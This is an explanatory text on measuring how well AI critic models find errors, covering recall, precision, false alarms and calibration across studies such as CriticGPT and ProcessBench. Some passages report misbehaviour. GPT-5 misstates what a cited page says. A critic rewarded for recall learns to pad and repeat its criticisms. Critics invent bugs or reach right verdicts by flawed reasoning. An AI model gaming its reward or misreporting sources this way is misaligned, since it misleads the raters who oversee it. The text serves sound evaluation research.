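A single recall figure is an average over whatever errors the evaluators happened to include. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested 14 model configurations on legal citations and varied the difficulty on purpose. Each model saw a passage with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited source, and had to decide whether the source supported the claim. Verma corrupted correct citations in three ways:

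- An easy error replaces the cited case with one from an unrelated document.
- A medium error replaces it with another case cited earlier in the same document.
- A hard error keeps the case but changes the page number.

The results for court opinions, in percent of corrupted citations that the model flagged, include these:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
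| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 44.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9 | 83.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8 | 90.3 | 59.8 |
| Range of all 14 configurations | 94.8–99.8 | 73.6–93.0 | 36.5–60.6 |

The models perform almost the same on easy errors. On hard ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash finds 23 percentage points more than Claude Opus 4.6, though it also flags more of the valid citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 does better than Gemini 2.5 Flash on medium errors but worse on hard ones, so the ranking depends on the difficulty.

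An evaluator could therefore change the overall recall substantially by changing the mix of easy and hard errors. For Claude Opus 4.6, recall would be about 93% on a test with 90% easy and 10% hard errors, and about 43% with the proportions reversed.

In one of the hard cases, a court opinion quotes an earlier case as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number in the citation from 364 to 371, but page 371 is about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page explicitly made the point about context. In about two thirds of the hard errors that GPT-5 missed, its explanation misstated what the page said.

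Recall on hard errors was higher on legal briefs, at 51.5–82.7%. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, which would make a wrong page stand out more, but he did not test this.

These figures probably overstate how well the models would do as critics for raters. Verma's models were given the citation to check, while a critic has to find the suspicious passage itself. Recall also counts only the verdict, so a model gets credit even if it rejects a corrupted citation for a bad reason. A smaller bias lowers the figures, because some altered citations may still support the claim by chance, and a model that correctly accepts one is marked as having missed an error.

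Nguyen and colleagues break recall down by type of error instead. They planted "surface" errors, such as a flipped sign or a changed index in an equation, and three types that require more context: false claims, faulty reasoning in proofs, and mistakes in the design or interpretation of experiments. On a subset of 24 papers, three of the systems found the following percentages:

| System | All errors | Experimental | Claim | Reasoning | Surface |
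|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.5 with a single prompt | 59.8 | 67.0 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 45.8 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial system | 26.5 | 35.4 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 18.8 |

OpenAIReview reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims. Compared with the single prompt, this adds 10 to 18 points on the error types that need context and almost nothing on surface errors. The overall gain of 12 points doesn't show this difference, or that the best system misses more than half of the surface errors, even though a reader could spot them within a single equation. It is therefore hard to guess in advance which errors will be difficult for a critic.

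The share of errors found also varies by subject. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 91.8% of the errors in econometrics papers and 45.7% of those in computational complexity papers. In mathematics, the single prompt did better than OpenAIReview.

Breakdowns of recall by error type are easy to get wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also ran four cheaper models on all 74 papers. In that test, OpenAIReview's overall recall was 45.4%, but its recall on every type of error was higher. This is impossible if both count the same errors, because overall recall is a weighted average of the recall on each type. The errors found add up to 4,214 in both counts, but the breakdown includes only 8,315 of the 9,285 total errors. It leaves out 970 errors, all of which OpenAIReview missed, so it overstates recall by type.

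### Severity, length and repeated attempts

In ordinary recall, a security hole and a misleading variable name count equally. Evaluators can instead weight each error by its severity and divide the total weight of the errors found by the total weight of all errors. Suppose an answer has nine minor errors with weight 1 and one severe error with weight 10. A critic that finds all the minor errors but misses the severe one has an ordinary recall of 90%, but a weighted recall of 9/19, or 47%. The weights are a matter of judgement, so reporting recall separately for severe errors is also useful.

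Severity is also easy to confuse with difficulty. The planted bugs in the study by McAleese and colleagues were both more severe and harder to find than the natural ones, so if recall differs between the two sets, we can't tell which property caused the difference.

McAleese and colleagues consistently found that longer critiques, which make more claims, had higher recall: they were more likely to catch a given bug, but they also contained more false complaints. Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience spent around fifty minutes on each critique and still caught far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge or the difficulty of the bugs.

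Limiting the number of complaints can lower a critic's recall. If each complaint names one error, a critic allowed only 5 complaints about an answer with 20 known errors cannot exceed a recall of 25%. Reviewer3 and an open-source system called 'coarse give only the 5–10 comments they rank as most important, while OpenAIReview averages 19. Nguyen and colleagues accept that recall may undervalue Reviewer3 and 'coarse for this reason. When both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 'coarse found 20.7% of the errors and a single prompt found 31.0%. A fairer comparison would allow every critic the same number of complaints, for example by counting only the errors named in its five most important ones.

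Training a critic to maximise recall makes the problem worse. When Wang and colleagues measured similarity by recall alone, their model learned to write far too many criticisms. Its training reward rose while its results on other tests got worse. F1 discouraged this at first, but after longer training the model started repeating the same criticism, and the researchers had to tell the scoring model to check for repetition.

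Recall also rises when a critic gets several attempts. If it has a probability p of naming an error on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts names it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a critic has a 40% chance of finding each error in a single attempt, three independent attempts would find 78% of the errors on average. But a critic that always finds the same 40% of errors also has an average recall of 40%, and further attempts add nothing. Real critics fall somewhere in between, so evaluators have to measure the gain from further attempts instead of calculating it from a single one.

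Running several different models usually helps more than rerunning one that misses the same errors each time. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, six models running in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the planted errors, compared with 71.6% for GPT-5.5, the best of the six. But a rater would have to read all six models' comments to get this benefit.

CriticGPT's search generates 28 candidate critiques and shows the rater only the one with the best combination of predicted quality and length, which has four comments on average. Recall is measured on that critique alone. An error that appears only in the other 27 counts as missed, because the rater never sees it.

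### How precise a recall figure is

Suppose a critic finds 160 of 200 planted errors, a recall of 80%. Another 200 errors of the same kind would give a somewhat different result. If the errors are independent, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, about 5.5 points, so the plausible range runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. Halving the margin would take 800 errors. If a second critic found 150 of a different 200 errors, the 5-point difference between the critics would have a margin of about 8 points and could easily be due to chance. Testing both critics on the same errors usually gives a more precise comparison.

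A critic's results on errors in the same paper are often not independent. It may find most of the errors in a paper on a subject it handles well and miss nearly all of them in a paper on another subject. Suppose the 200 errors are spread evenly across 20 papers, and the correlation between results within a paper is 0.1. The margin of error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.1), or 1.38, from 5.5 to 7.6 points.

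Nguyen and colleagues account for this by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random, instead of single errors, and recalculating recall each time. Their 95% interval for the best system's recall is about 66% to 77%. Intervals can be very wide for small categories, such as 0% to 33% for Reviewer3's 10% recall on reasoning errors.

### Errors that nobody recorded

The margin of error covers only errors like those on record. Suppose an answer contains ten errors and evaluators know about four of them. A critic that names three of the four known errors and one of the other six has a measured recall of 75% but a true recall of 40%. The measured figure applies to unrecorded errors only if they are as easy to find as the recorded ones, and they are often harder to find.

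Human reviews can show what a list of planted errors leaves out. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI comments on 70 machine-learning papers with the official human reviews. People wrote 39% of all the comments, but 80% of those about problems with a paper as a whole, such as its lack of novelty. None of the planted errors were of this kind, so a recall of 71.6% doesn't measure whether the system would notice such problems. A language model chose the planted errors, and it may have favoured mistakes that are easy for language models to notice.

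Ratings of comprehensiveness cover unrecorded errors in principle, but raters can mark a critique down only for omissions they know about.

Evaluators can also have experts check the complaints that match no error on the list and add the ones they confirm. Doing this for only one critic makes its recall look better than it is, because the critic found every error that was added. In the example above, the list would grow to five errors, of which the critic found four, so its measured recall would rise to 80% while its true recall stayed at 40%. The list becomes fairer if evaluators also add errors found by other critics and by experts who have not seen any critique.

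## How is it measured whether a critic's complaints are true?

When evaluators count single complaints, precision is

precision = (complaints that are right) / (all complaints)

Precision is harder to measure than recall because evaluators have to judge every complaint the critic makes, whereas for recall they only compare the critique with a list of errors they compiled before the test. The complaints they judge include those not on the list.

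Take again the function `n_lists`, in which a contractor planted the bug `[[]] * n`. Suppose the same file contains a second function, `reverse_list`, which returns `input_list[:-1]` and so drops the last item instead of reversing the list. None of these three complaints matches the planted bug:

- "`n_lists` crashes when n is 0" is false, because the function then returns an empty list.
- "The function name n_lists is not very descriptive", which McAleese and colleagues use in their own illustration, is arguable but trivial.
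- "`reverse_list` does not reverse the list" is a real error that nobody recorded.

If only complaints that match planted errors count as correct, all three complaints lower the critic's measured precision. Provided the matches are sound, that figure is a lower bound on the true precision until somebody checks the unmatched complaints.

Counting only the complaints that match planted errors can greatly understate a critic's precision. Suppose a critic makes 200 complaints and 60 of them match planted errors, so its precision is at least 30%. Experts then check a random 50 of the other 140 and find 15 real errors, 20 accurate but trivial remarks and 15 false claims. At the same rates, all 140 would contain 42 real errors, 56 trivial remarks and 42 false claims. The critic's precision is then about 51% if only real errors count, and about 79% if every accurate remark does. Both estimates have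 a margin of error of about 9 percentage points because the experts read only 50 complaints.

Evaluators have to repeat this check for each new critic, because each one will make new complaints. Trębacz and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave OpenAI's code reviewer more computing time. Their test set contained only issues people had already identified, so they could not tell whether the reviewer's additional findings were correct without further human checking.

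### Invented problems and nitpicks

Raters in the CriticGPT study scored each critique from 1 ("no") to 7 ("yes") on whether it had at least one "NITPICK", and separately on whether it had at least one "FAKE PROBLEM", which the paper also calls a hallucinated bug. A fake problem misdescribes the answer, while a nitpick can be accurate but is about something too small to matter.

An invented bug can lead a rater to mark down correct code. A nitpick mostly just takes time to read, unless the critic presents it as serious. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a technically correct comment can still have negative value, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook.

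Some complaints are partly true. In one CriticGPT sample, a program encrypts a message but throws away the authentication tag, a short code that would reveal whether anyone had altered the message. CriticGPT rightly objects to this. It also objects that the program loads the library pycryptodome under the name `Crypto` instead of the "preferred" name `Cryptodome`, and warns of a clash with an outdated library. McAleese and colleagues note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but don't say which. The complaint about the name is more likely to be the one they mean, but only part of it is wrong. CriticGPT is right that the libraries can clash if a computer has both, but the name `Cryptodome` belongs to a separately installed version of the package. A rater who knows the library and one who doesn't could easily answer the question about fake problems differently.

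Human critiques contained far fewer invented problems and nitpicks than model critiques on both of the study's test sets. CriticGPT produced fewer of them than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still describe the absolute rate as quite high.

These rates count critiques with at least one bad complaint, so they depend on how many complaints each critique contains. If each complaint has an independent 10% chance of being invented, a critic that makes two complaints per critique would include an invented problem in 19% of its critiques, and one that makes seven would do so in 52%, even though both have the same precision per complaint.

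### Clean answers and matched pairs

Both CriticGPT test sets consist of buggy code, so the rates of invented problems apply only to code with real bugs. The critic may invent problems at a different rate when there are no bugs, especially if most of its training examples contained one. To measure that, evaluators need bug-free answers as a control.

Flawed answers can differ from clean ones in ways besides their errors, and a critic might pick up on those differences. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, and the wrong solutions tend to be longer. On problems from the MATH dataset, wrong solutions averaged 6.8 steps and right ones 6.0. A critic that simply flagged long solutions would do somewhat better than chance. Matched pairs remove this advantage because the critic sees the same item once with the error and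 once without it.

Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) built such pairs in *RPCBench* to test models that recommend books, films, shops and other things. A language model wrote a request that the assistant could answer from the information supplied, then introduced one flaw into it. In one pair, a user asks about a book that the supplied catalogue lists under the publisher The New Press. The clean request names that publisher, and the flawed one is identical except that it names Harvard University Press.

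Eleven models each answered both versions of 400 requests, which makes 4,400 pairs of responses. Three of the eleven, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, also served as the judges of whether each response pointed out a faulty premise. The results, with some cells filled in by subtraction, were:

| | Flawed version flagged | Flawed version not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
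| Clean version flagged | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Clean version not flagged | 2,158 | 2,218 | 4,376 |
| Total | 2,176 | 2,224 | 4,400 |

The models detected 2,176 of the flaws (49.45%) and raised false alarms on 24 of the 4,400 clean requests (0.55%). In 2,158 pairs, they flagged the flawed version and accepted the clean one. Only the other 18 detections came with a false alarm on the matching clean request, so a general tendency to flag requests can't explain many of them.

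RPCBench tests whether models point out flaws in a user's request without being asked to look for them, while a critic reviews another model's answer. A critic told to find faults would probably flag more clean items, so the benchmark's design is a better guide for testing critics than the 0.55% figure.

The control works only if the clean items really are clean. In mathematics, evaluators might be tempted to accept every solution that reaches the right final answer. Zheng and colleagues instead asked experts with doctoral-level training to check each step. They kept a solution only if three of at most five experts agreed about the first error, or agreed that there was none, and discarded about 30% of the solutions. Among those with a right final answer, the share that still contained an error was:

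| Source of the problems | Share with an error |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (Olympiad-level problems) | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (Olympiad-level problems) | 51.8% |

If evaluators treated every Omni-MATH solution with a right final answer as error-free, a critic with 80% recall and a true false-alarm rate of 5% would get a measured false-alarm rate of about 44%, by the formula given earlier for wrong labels. But the solutions discarded during expert checking may include particularly hard ones, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

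### From a false-alarm rate to precision

With recall and the false-alarm rate, evaluators can calculate what share of a critic's flags would be right in a particular setting. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate,

precision = w × r / (w × r + (1 − w) × f)

Take a critic that flags 80% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, and give it 2,000 answers to review:

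| Share of answers that are wrong | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 800 of 1,000 | 150 of 1,000 | 84% |
| A fifth | 320 of 400 | 240 of 1,600 | 57% |
| A twentieth | 80 of 100 | 285 of 1,900 | 22% |

In the last row, almost four out of five flags would be mistaken. The critic would need a false-alarm rate of about 1% to reach 80% precision there with the same recall. Showing that the rate is this low takes many clean answers. Even if a critic raised no false alarms on 300 independent clean answers, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval would still be about 1%. With the rates from RPCBench, precision would be about 83% if 5% of requests were flawed, but the models would miss half of the flaws.

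Evaluators can't measure a critic's false-alarm rate, the share of sound answers it flags, on a test set made only of wrong answers. Every answer the critic flags is wrong, so its precision per answer is always 100%, and a critic that flags everything also gets perfect recall. Evaluators can still count false complaints about the wrong answers, but they can't calculate how often the critic would cause a rater to waste time on a sound answer or reject it. This matters most where most answers are sound.

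### Scores that combine both sides

ProcessBench asks the critic to name the first wrong step in a solution, or to answer that all steps are right. In one example, the solution claims that cos θ equals cos(180° − θ), although the two have opposite signs, and the critic has to name that step. Zheng and colleagues calculate accuracy separately on the 2,221 wrong solutions and the 1,179 right ones in the benchmark's four sets, then combine the two accuracies a and b in their harmonic mean, which they call F1:

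F1 = 2 × a × b / (a + b)

A critic scores 0 if it accepts everything or objects to everything. Zheng and colleagues chose this score to balance being too critical against failing to find errors. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 87.9 over the four sets, and GPT-4o averaged 61.9. This F1 differs from the usual one, which combines precision and recall.

The harmonic mean treats both sides alike, so it can't tell a critic that raises many false alarms from one that misses many errors. Two invented critics have the same score:

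| | Critic C | Critic D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 95% | 65% |
| Right answers accepted | 65% | 95% |
| Harmonic mean | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Precision if half the answers are wrong | 73.1% | 92.9% |
| Precision if a twentieth are wrong | 12.5% | 40.6% |

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report in *RefCritic* that their two critics averaged 77.1 and 68.0 on ProcessBench. They give only combined scores, without separate results for right and wrong solutions, so the better critic's 82.0 on the MATH problems is compatible with any false-alarm rate from 0 to about 30%. They describe the score as the harmonic mean of "precision" on right and wrong solutions, although they say they follow ProcessBench, which uses accuracy.

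Scoring a critic on whether it names the right step also doesn't check its explanation. In a preliminary experiment, Tang and colleagues trained a critic on about 10,000 example critiques and tested it on answers to AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The critic's share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%. But when the answering model revised its work using the trained critic's critiques, it solved 15.0% of the problems, compared with 14.5% using critiques from the untrained model. Tang and colleagues found that the critic often reached correct verdicts through flawed reasoning and gave vague advice.

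The 80.6% may be unimpressive, because the answering model solved only 14.4% of the problems on its first attempt. If the test used a representative sample of its answers, a critic that called every answer wrong would have been correct about 86% of the time.

Tang and colleagues then rewarded the critic for how often the answering model corrected a wrong solution after reading the critique. The answering model solved 21.2% of the problems after revision, compared with 19.6% when the same amount of further training rewarded the critic only for its verdict. A successful revision suggests that a complaint was useful but doesn't prove it was true, because a second attempt can succeed by luck.

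Publishing both accuracies avoids much of the ambiguity. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, do so for a small model that criticises each step of its own reasoning. They first trained it on example critiques and then used reinforcement learning. Their averages over five sets of mathematics problems are below, along with the precision they would imply:

| | Examples only | With reinforcement learning |
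|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 98.8% | 89.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 11.4% | 42.6% |
| Average F1 | 20.0 | 56.1 |
| Implied precision if half the answers are wrong | 90% | 81% |
| Implied precision if a twentieth are wrong | 33% | 18% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the F1 score but lowered the precision. Most developers would probably still prefer the version trained this way, since the earlier one misses almost nine in ten wrong answers. But the false-alarm rate also rose from 1.2% to 10.2%, which matters to a developer whose raters mostly see correct answers. These figures are based on known final answers. Xu and colleagues also report an F1 of 67.4 for judging individual steps, but those labels came from GPT-5-mini.

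Other combined scores can reward a useless critic. *MPBench* (2025) averages two standard F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for right steps. If 80% of the steps are right, a critic that approves every step gets 0 on the wrong steps and 0.89 on the right ones, for an average of 0.44. The harmonic mean in ProcessBench would give the same critic 0.

### Trading recall for precision

Making a critic more likely to object often raises both recall and false alarms. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that strengthening a pattern of internal activity linked to criticism raised accuracy on wrong solutions in ProcessBench by 5% for every model tested. In a few cases, including Qwen3-4B, accuracy on right solutions fell, but the paper calls the drop insignificant, and the combined score still improved.

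McAleese and colleagues saw the same pattern across their models: those that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. They built a search procedure that lets a developer choose the balance without retraining the critic. It relies on the format of CriticGPT's critiques, in which each comment follows a quotation from the answer. It also uses a reward model, which they had trained to predict how contractors would rank critiques for overall quality. The search works as follows:

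1. Add the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. Sample four continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end marker from each, along with any last paragraph that contains no quotation. Open a new quotation and sample four continuations of each critique.
4. Keep the best two again and continue in this way until there have been four rounds.
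5. Choose one critique from all the rounds.

The first round produces 4 candidates and each of the other three produces 8, which makes 28. The search then selects the candidate with the highest value of

reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

A higher length modifier favours longer critiques. With invented scores for three candidates, the totals would be:

| Candidate | Reward model score | Total with modifier 0 | Total with modifier 0.2 | Total with modifier 0.5 |
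|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 4 passages | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 passages | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

The search would select the shortest critique with a modifier of 0, the middle one with 0.2 and the longest with 0.5. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, with which CriticGPT's critiques quoted an average of 2, 3, 4 and 5 passages. Their standard version averages 4.

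On the natural bugs, longer critiques were more comprehensive across the four settings but contained more invented problems and nitpicks. ChatGPT with the same search and reward model averaged 4 to 7 passages per critique. It became more comprehensive but never reached high precision. Contractors working with CriticGPT achieved combinations of comprehensiveness and precision that no model achieved alone.

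The axes of this curve are win rates, so it doesn't show what share of a critic's complaints is true. The reward model predicts what contractors will like, so an invented bug that convinces them could raise the score the model gives.

McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which balance would help raters most. Ideally they would collect a separate set of ratings with each setting, train a model on each set and compare the results, but they considered this too expensive.

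Part of the choice between a longer and a shorter critique can be calculated. Suppose a critic that makes two complaints per answer is right in 1.4 of them on average, and one that makes four is right in 2.0. Precision falls from 70% to 50%, but the choice depends on the two additional complaints, which are right only 30% of the time (0.6 of 2). With the figures used earlier for OpenAI's formula, a complaint was worth showing if its chance of being right was above 21% when it took 5 minutes to check, or above 43% when it took 20. The longer critique would therefore be better if checking takes 5 minutes, and the shorter one if it takes 20.

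A better critic, better information for the critic, or selecting which answers people review can improve precision and recall together. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques had high reward model scores, reviewers were more likely to find a problem and saw fewer hallucinated problems. However, errors in low-priority answers may then go unreviewed.

### Precision in deployed code reviewers

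OpenAI's deployed code reviewer gives up some recall for precision. Trębacz and colleagues call this balance an opinionated guess, and users can change it with written instructions. Tests with instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible also produced a trade-off curve. GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole code base, had higher precision and recall than GPT-5.

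Human graders also examined AI models' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, given only the changed code, found many important problems but raised many false alarms. Comments from GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically to review code, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

Once a reviewer is in use, developers' reactions provide an easier measure. Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments by OpenAI's reviewer, with rates of 53% for code changes written by people and 46% for those written by OpenAI's coding agent. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), a company's account of its own review bot, similarly defines precision as the share of the bot's suggestions that developers adopted. To measure this, a language model lists the suggestions made on each proposed code change and checks which ones the final version reflects.

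The share of comments that authors act on (the adoption rate) can differ a lot from the share that are true (the precision). Suppose one reviewer makes 100 comments, 60 of them right, and authors act on 45 of the right ones and 8 of the wrong ones. Another reviewer makes 100 comments, 80 of them right but many of them minor, and authors act on 50 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones. Both reviewers have an adoption rate of 53%, but the first has a precision of 60% and the second 80%. To measure that difference, someone has to check a random sample of all the comments, including those that authors ignored.

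## Does a critic's confidence match how often it is right?

Precision is an average over all of a critic's complaints, but a rater has to decide about each complaint separately. The critic's confidence can guide that decision if it is calibrated, which means formally that, for every confidence level c,

P(complaint is right | confidence = c) = c

The same definition applies to verdicts on whole answers. Poor calibration leads to bad decisions about what to check. With the figures used earlier, a complaint that takes 20 minutes to check is worth showing only if it has more than a 43% chance of being right. If a critic assigns 60% confidence to complaints that are right 30% of the time, raters will check many complaints they should have skipped.

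### Measuring calibration on a small example

Suppose critic E makes 100 complaints and uses only three confidence levels. Experts check every complaint, with these invented results:

| Confidence | Complaints | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 10 points |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0 points |

A reliability diagram plots a critic's confidence on the horizontal axis and how often the critic is right on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated critic lie on the diagonal. Two of critic E's points lie below it, so E is overconfident at those confidence levels.

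Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls it the most common calibration measure in deep learning. It is the average gap, weighted by the number of complaints n in each group i out of N in total:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |share rightᵢ − average confidenceᵢ|

For critic E, this is 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 12 percentage points, or 0.12.

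The Brier score compares each confidence p with the outcome o, which is 1 if the complaint is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − o)²

At 90% confidence, a right complaint adds 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the 40 complaints in that group add 28 × 0.01 + 12 × 0.81 = 10.0. The other two groups add 10.4 and 4.2, for a total of 24.6. Dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.246. Lower is better for both measures.

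Real critics use many confidence levels, so evaluators have to sort complaints into bins before they can calculate ECE. Binning can hide calibration errors. Suppose a bin contains 50 complaints at 81% confidence, all of them right, and 50 at 89%, 70% of them right. The average confidence and the accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

Small samples have the opposite effect and raise the measured ECE. If a perfectly calibrated critic makes 350 complaints, sorted into ten bins of 35 with about 80% right in each, chance alone produces an average ECE of about 5 points.

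### Calibrated but useless, or miscalibrated but informative

Two more invented critics make the same 100 complaints, of which 54 are right. Critic F gives every complaint a confidence of 54%. Critic G gives 95% to every right complaint and 85% to every wrong one.

Evaluators can use the AUC (area under the curve) to compare how well critics' confidences rank complaints. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right complaint has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) notes that confidences drawn at random have an expected AUC of 0.5.

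| | Critic E | Critic F | Critic G |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.12 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Brier score | 0.246 | 0.248 | 0.334 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A rater can't use Critic F's confidence to decide which complaints to check, even though its ECE is perfect. Critic G has the worst ECE and Brier score, but a rater who ignores its complaints below 90% confidence would see every correct complaint and no wrong ones.

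The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking. Critics E and F score almost the same because E's overconfidence offsets its better ranking of complaints. If evaluators replaced E's confidence levels of 90%, 60% and 30% with the observed rates of 70%, 50% and 30%, its Brier score would fall to 0.226 and its AUC would stay at 0.66.

Poor calibration is therefore easier to repair than poor ranking. Evaluators can learn a correction for poor calibration from one set of checked complaints and test it on another, but no correction would make critic F informative.

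### Where the confidence comes from

Saunders and colleagues got their two probabilities, one for an answer having a flaw and one for a critique being valid and helpful, by training the model to answer yes-or-no questions. Instead of the yes or no itself, they used the probabilities that the model assigned to the two words:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

They call the result the critiqueability score for an answer and the helpfulness score for a critique. In one of their examples, a summary has "principals" instead of "principles". A critique proposing the correct spelling got a helpfulness score of 0.73, and one proposing to add an "l" got 0.13. A human labeller marked only the first as helpful.

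The first five of the ten randomly chosen examples in the paper's appendix contain 30 critiques. Fifteen have a helpfulness score above 0.5. Their scores average 0.67, and labellers marked ten of them (67%) as helpful. The other fifteen average 0.20, and labellers marked five of them (33%) as helpful. Thirty critiques of five answers are far too few to establish calibration, and the labels are noisy. For an answer about a strange story, labellers marked a critique that it "could mention the Transitioners" as helpful, but not a critique that it "should mention the Transitioners".

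Evaluators can also sample a model's verdict many times and use the share of samples that agree, or simply ask the model to state a percentage. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared both methods with token probabilities, the model's probabilities for the words of its verdict. They tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. Their results for stated percentages include these:

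| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.121 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 0.71 |

The two best models have nearly the same accuracy and ECE, but DeepSeek-R1 has a clearly better Brier score, so its confidence probably separates right from wrong verdicts better. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so the scoring may have counted unusable or inconsistent verdicts as wrong. That would explain part of the model's high ECE.

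No method of obtaining confidence is best everywhere. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) tested similar methods on three sets of factual claims: SciFact, FeLMWk and HoVER. Both studies included GPT-4o, with these ECEs:

| Test | Stated percentage | Token probability | Agreement or consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
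| SciFact | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| FeLMWk | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| HoVER | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The last column combines two methods. Tian and colleagues counted agreement among ten samples, while the fact-checking study checked whether the model's judgements stay consistent under different assumptions. Checking consistency was the best of the three methods in the fact-checking study, but counting agreement was the worst on JudgeBench.

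GPT-4o is an old model, and the confidence that newer models state matches their accuracy better. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) asked models for a true-or-false judgement and a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao then added to the prompt a warning that the model had been overconfident in past evaluations and an instruction to argue for both verdicts before deciding. With these additions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8% on 2,700 examples that test whether a text is faithful to its source. Newer models largely kept their accuracy with the longer prompt, while older ones such as GPT-4o lost some.

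The warning is the same whether or not a model is overconfident, so evaluators would have to check its effect for each new critic. But token probabilities are often unavailable. According to Hsiao, Claude models have never provided them to outside users, and Gemini stopped doing so with version 3.1 Pro.

Training can also damage calibration. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to describe their own behaviour consistently, cites evidence that language models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. CriticGPT's developers used reinforcement learning, so a critic trained the same way needs its calibration tested again after training.

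Confidence can also come from checks outside the model. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses a verifier to check individual claims in a model's reasoning, and treats the share that pass as a trust score for the conclusion. On 484 items, of which 81% were correct, this score was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.111. The paper reports that it was still better calibrated than the models' own stated confidence, including on 958 shared items. The two methods' ECEs alone don't show this advantage, because models that stated their confidence together with the answer had an ECE of 0.108, though on a different set of items.

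A critic's measured calibration also depends on what evaluators count as success. *A-ProS* (2026) studies critics that give hints after a program fails, each with a confidence score, and counts a hint as successful if the next attempt passes. That attempt can fail after a correct hint if the programming model doesn't apply it successfully, or pass after a wrong hint if the model solves the problem anyway. The resulting ECE measures how well the critic's confidence predicts repairs, which may differ from how well it predicts whether the critic's complaints are true.

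### A fact-checker that hands over its uncertain cases

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows what calibrated confidence can achieve. Their model does more than a critic that only writes complaints, because it gives a verdict on a sentence with evidence and reasoning, but its confidence score would work for critics too.

The test set consists of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to real users. Three trained raters labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label was the reference. The fact-checking model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits each sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, assesses each claim and then rates the whole sentence.

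Jain and colleagues ran this process 50 times for each sentence. A program discarded the outputs that did not follow the required format, which left an average of about 33 per sentence. The majority verdict became the model's rating, and the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with it became the confidence. Since there were only two verdicts, the confidence was always at least 50%.

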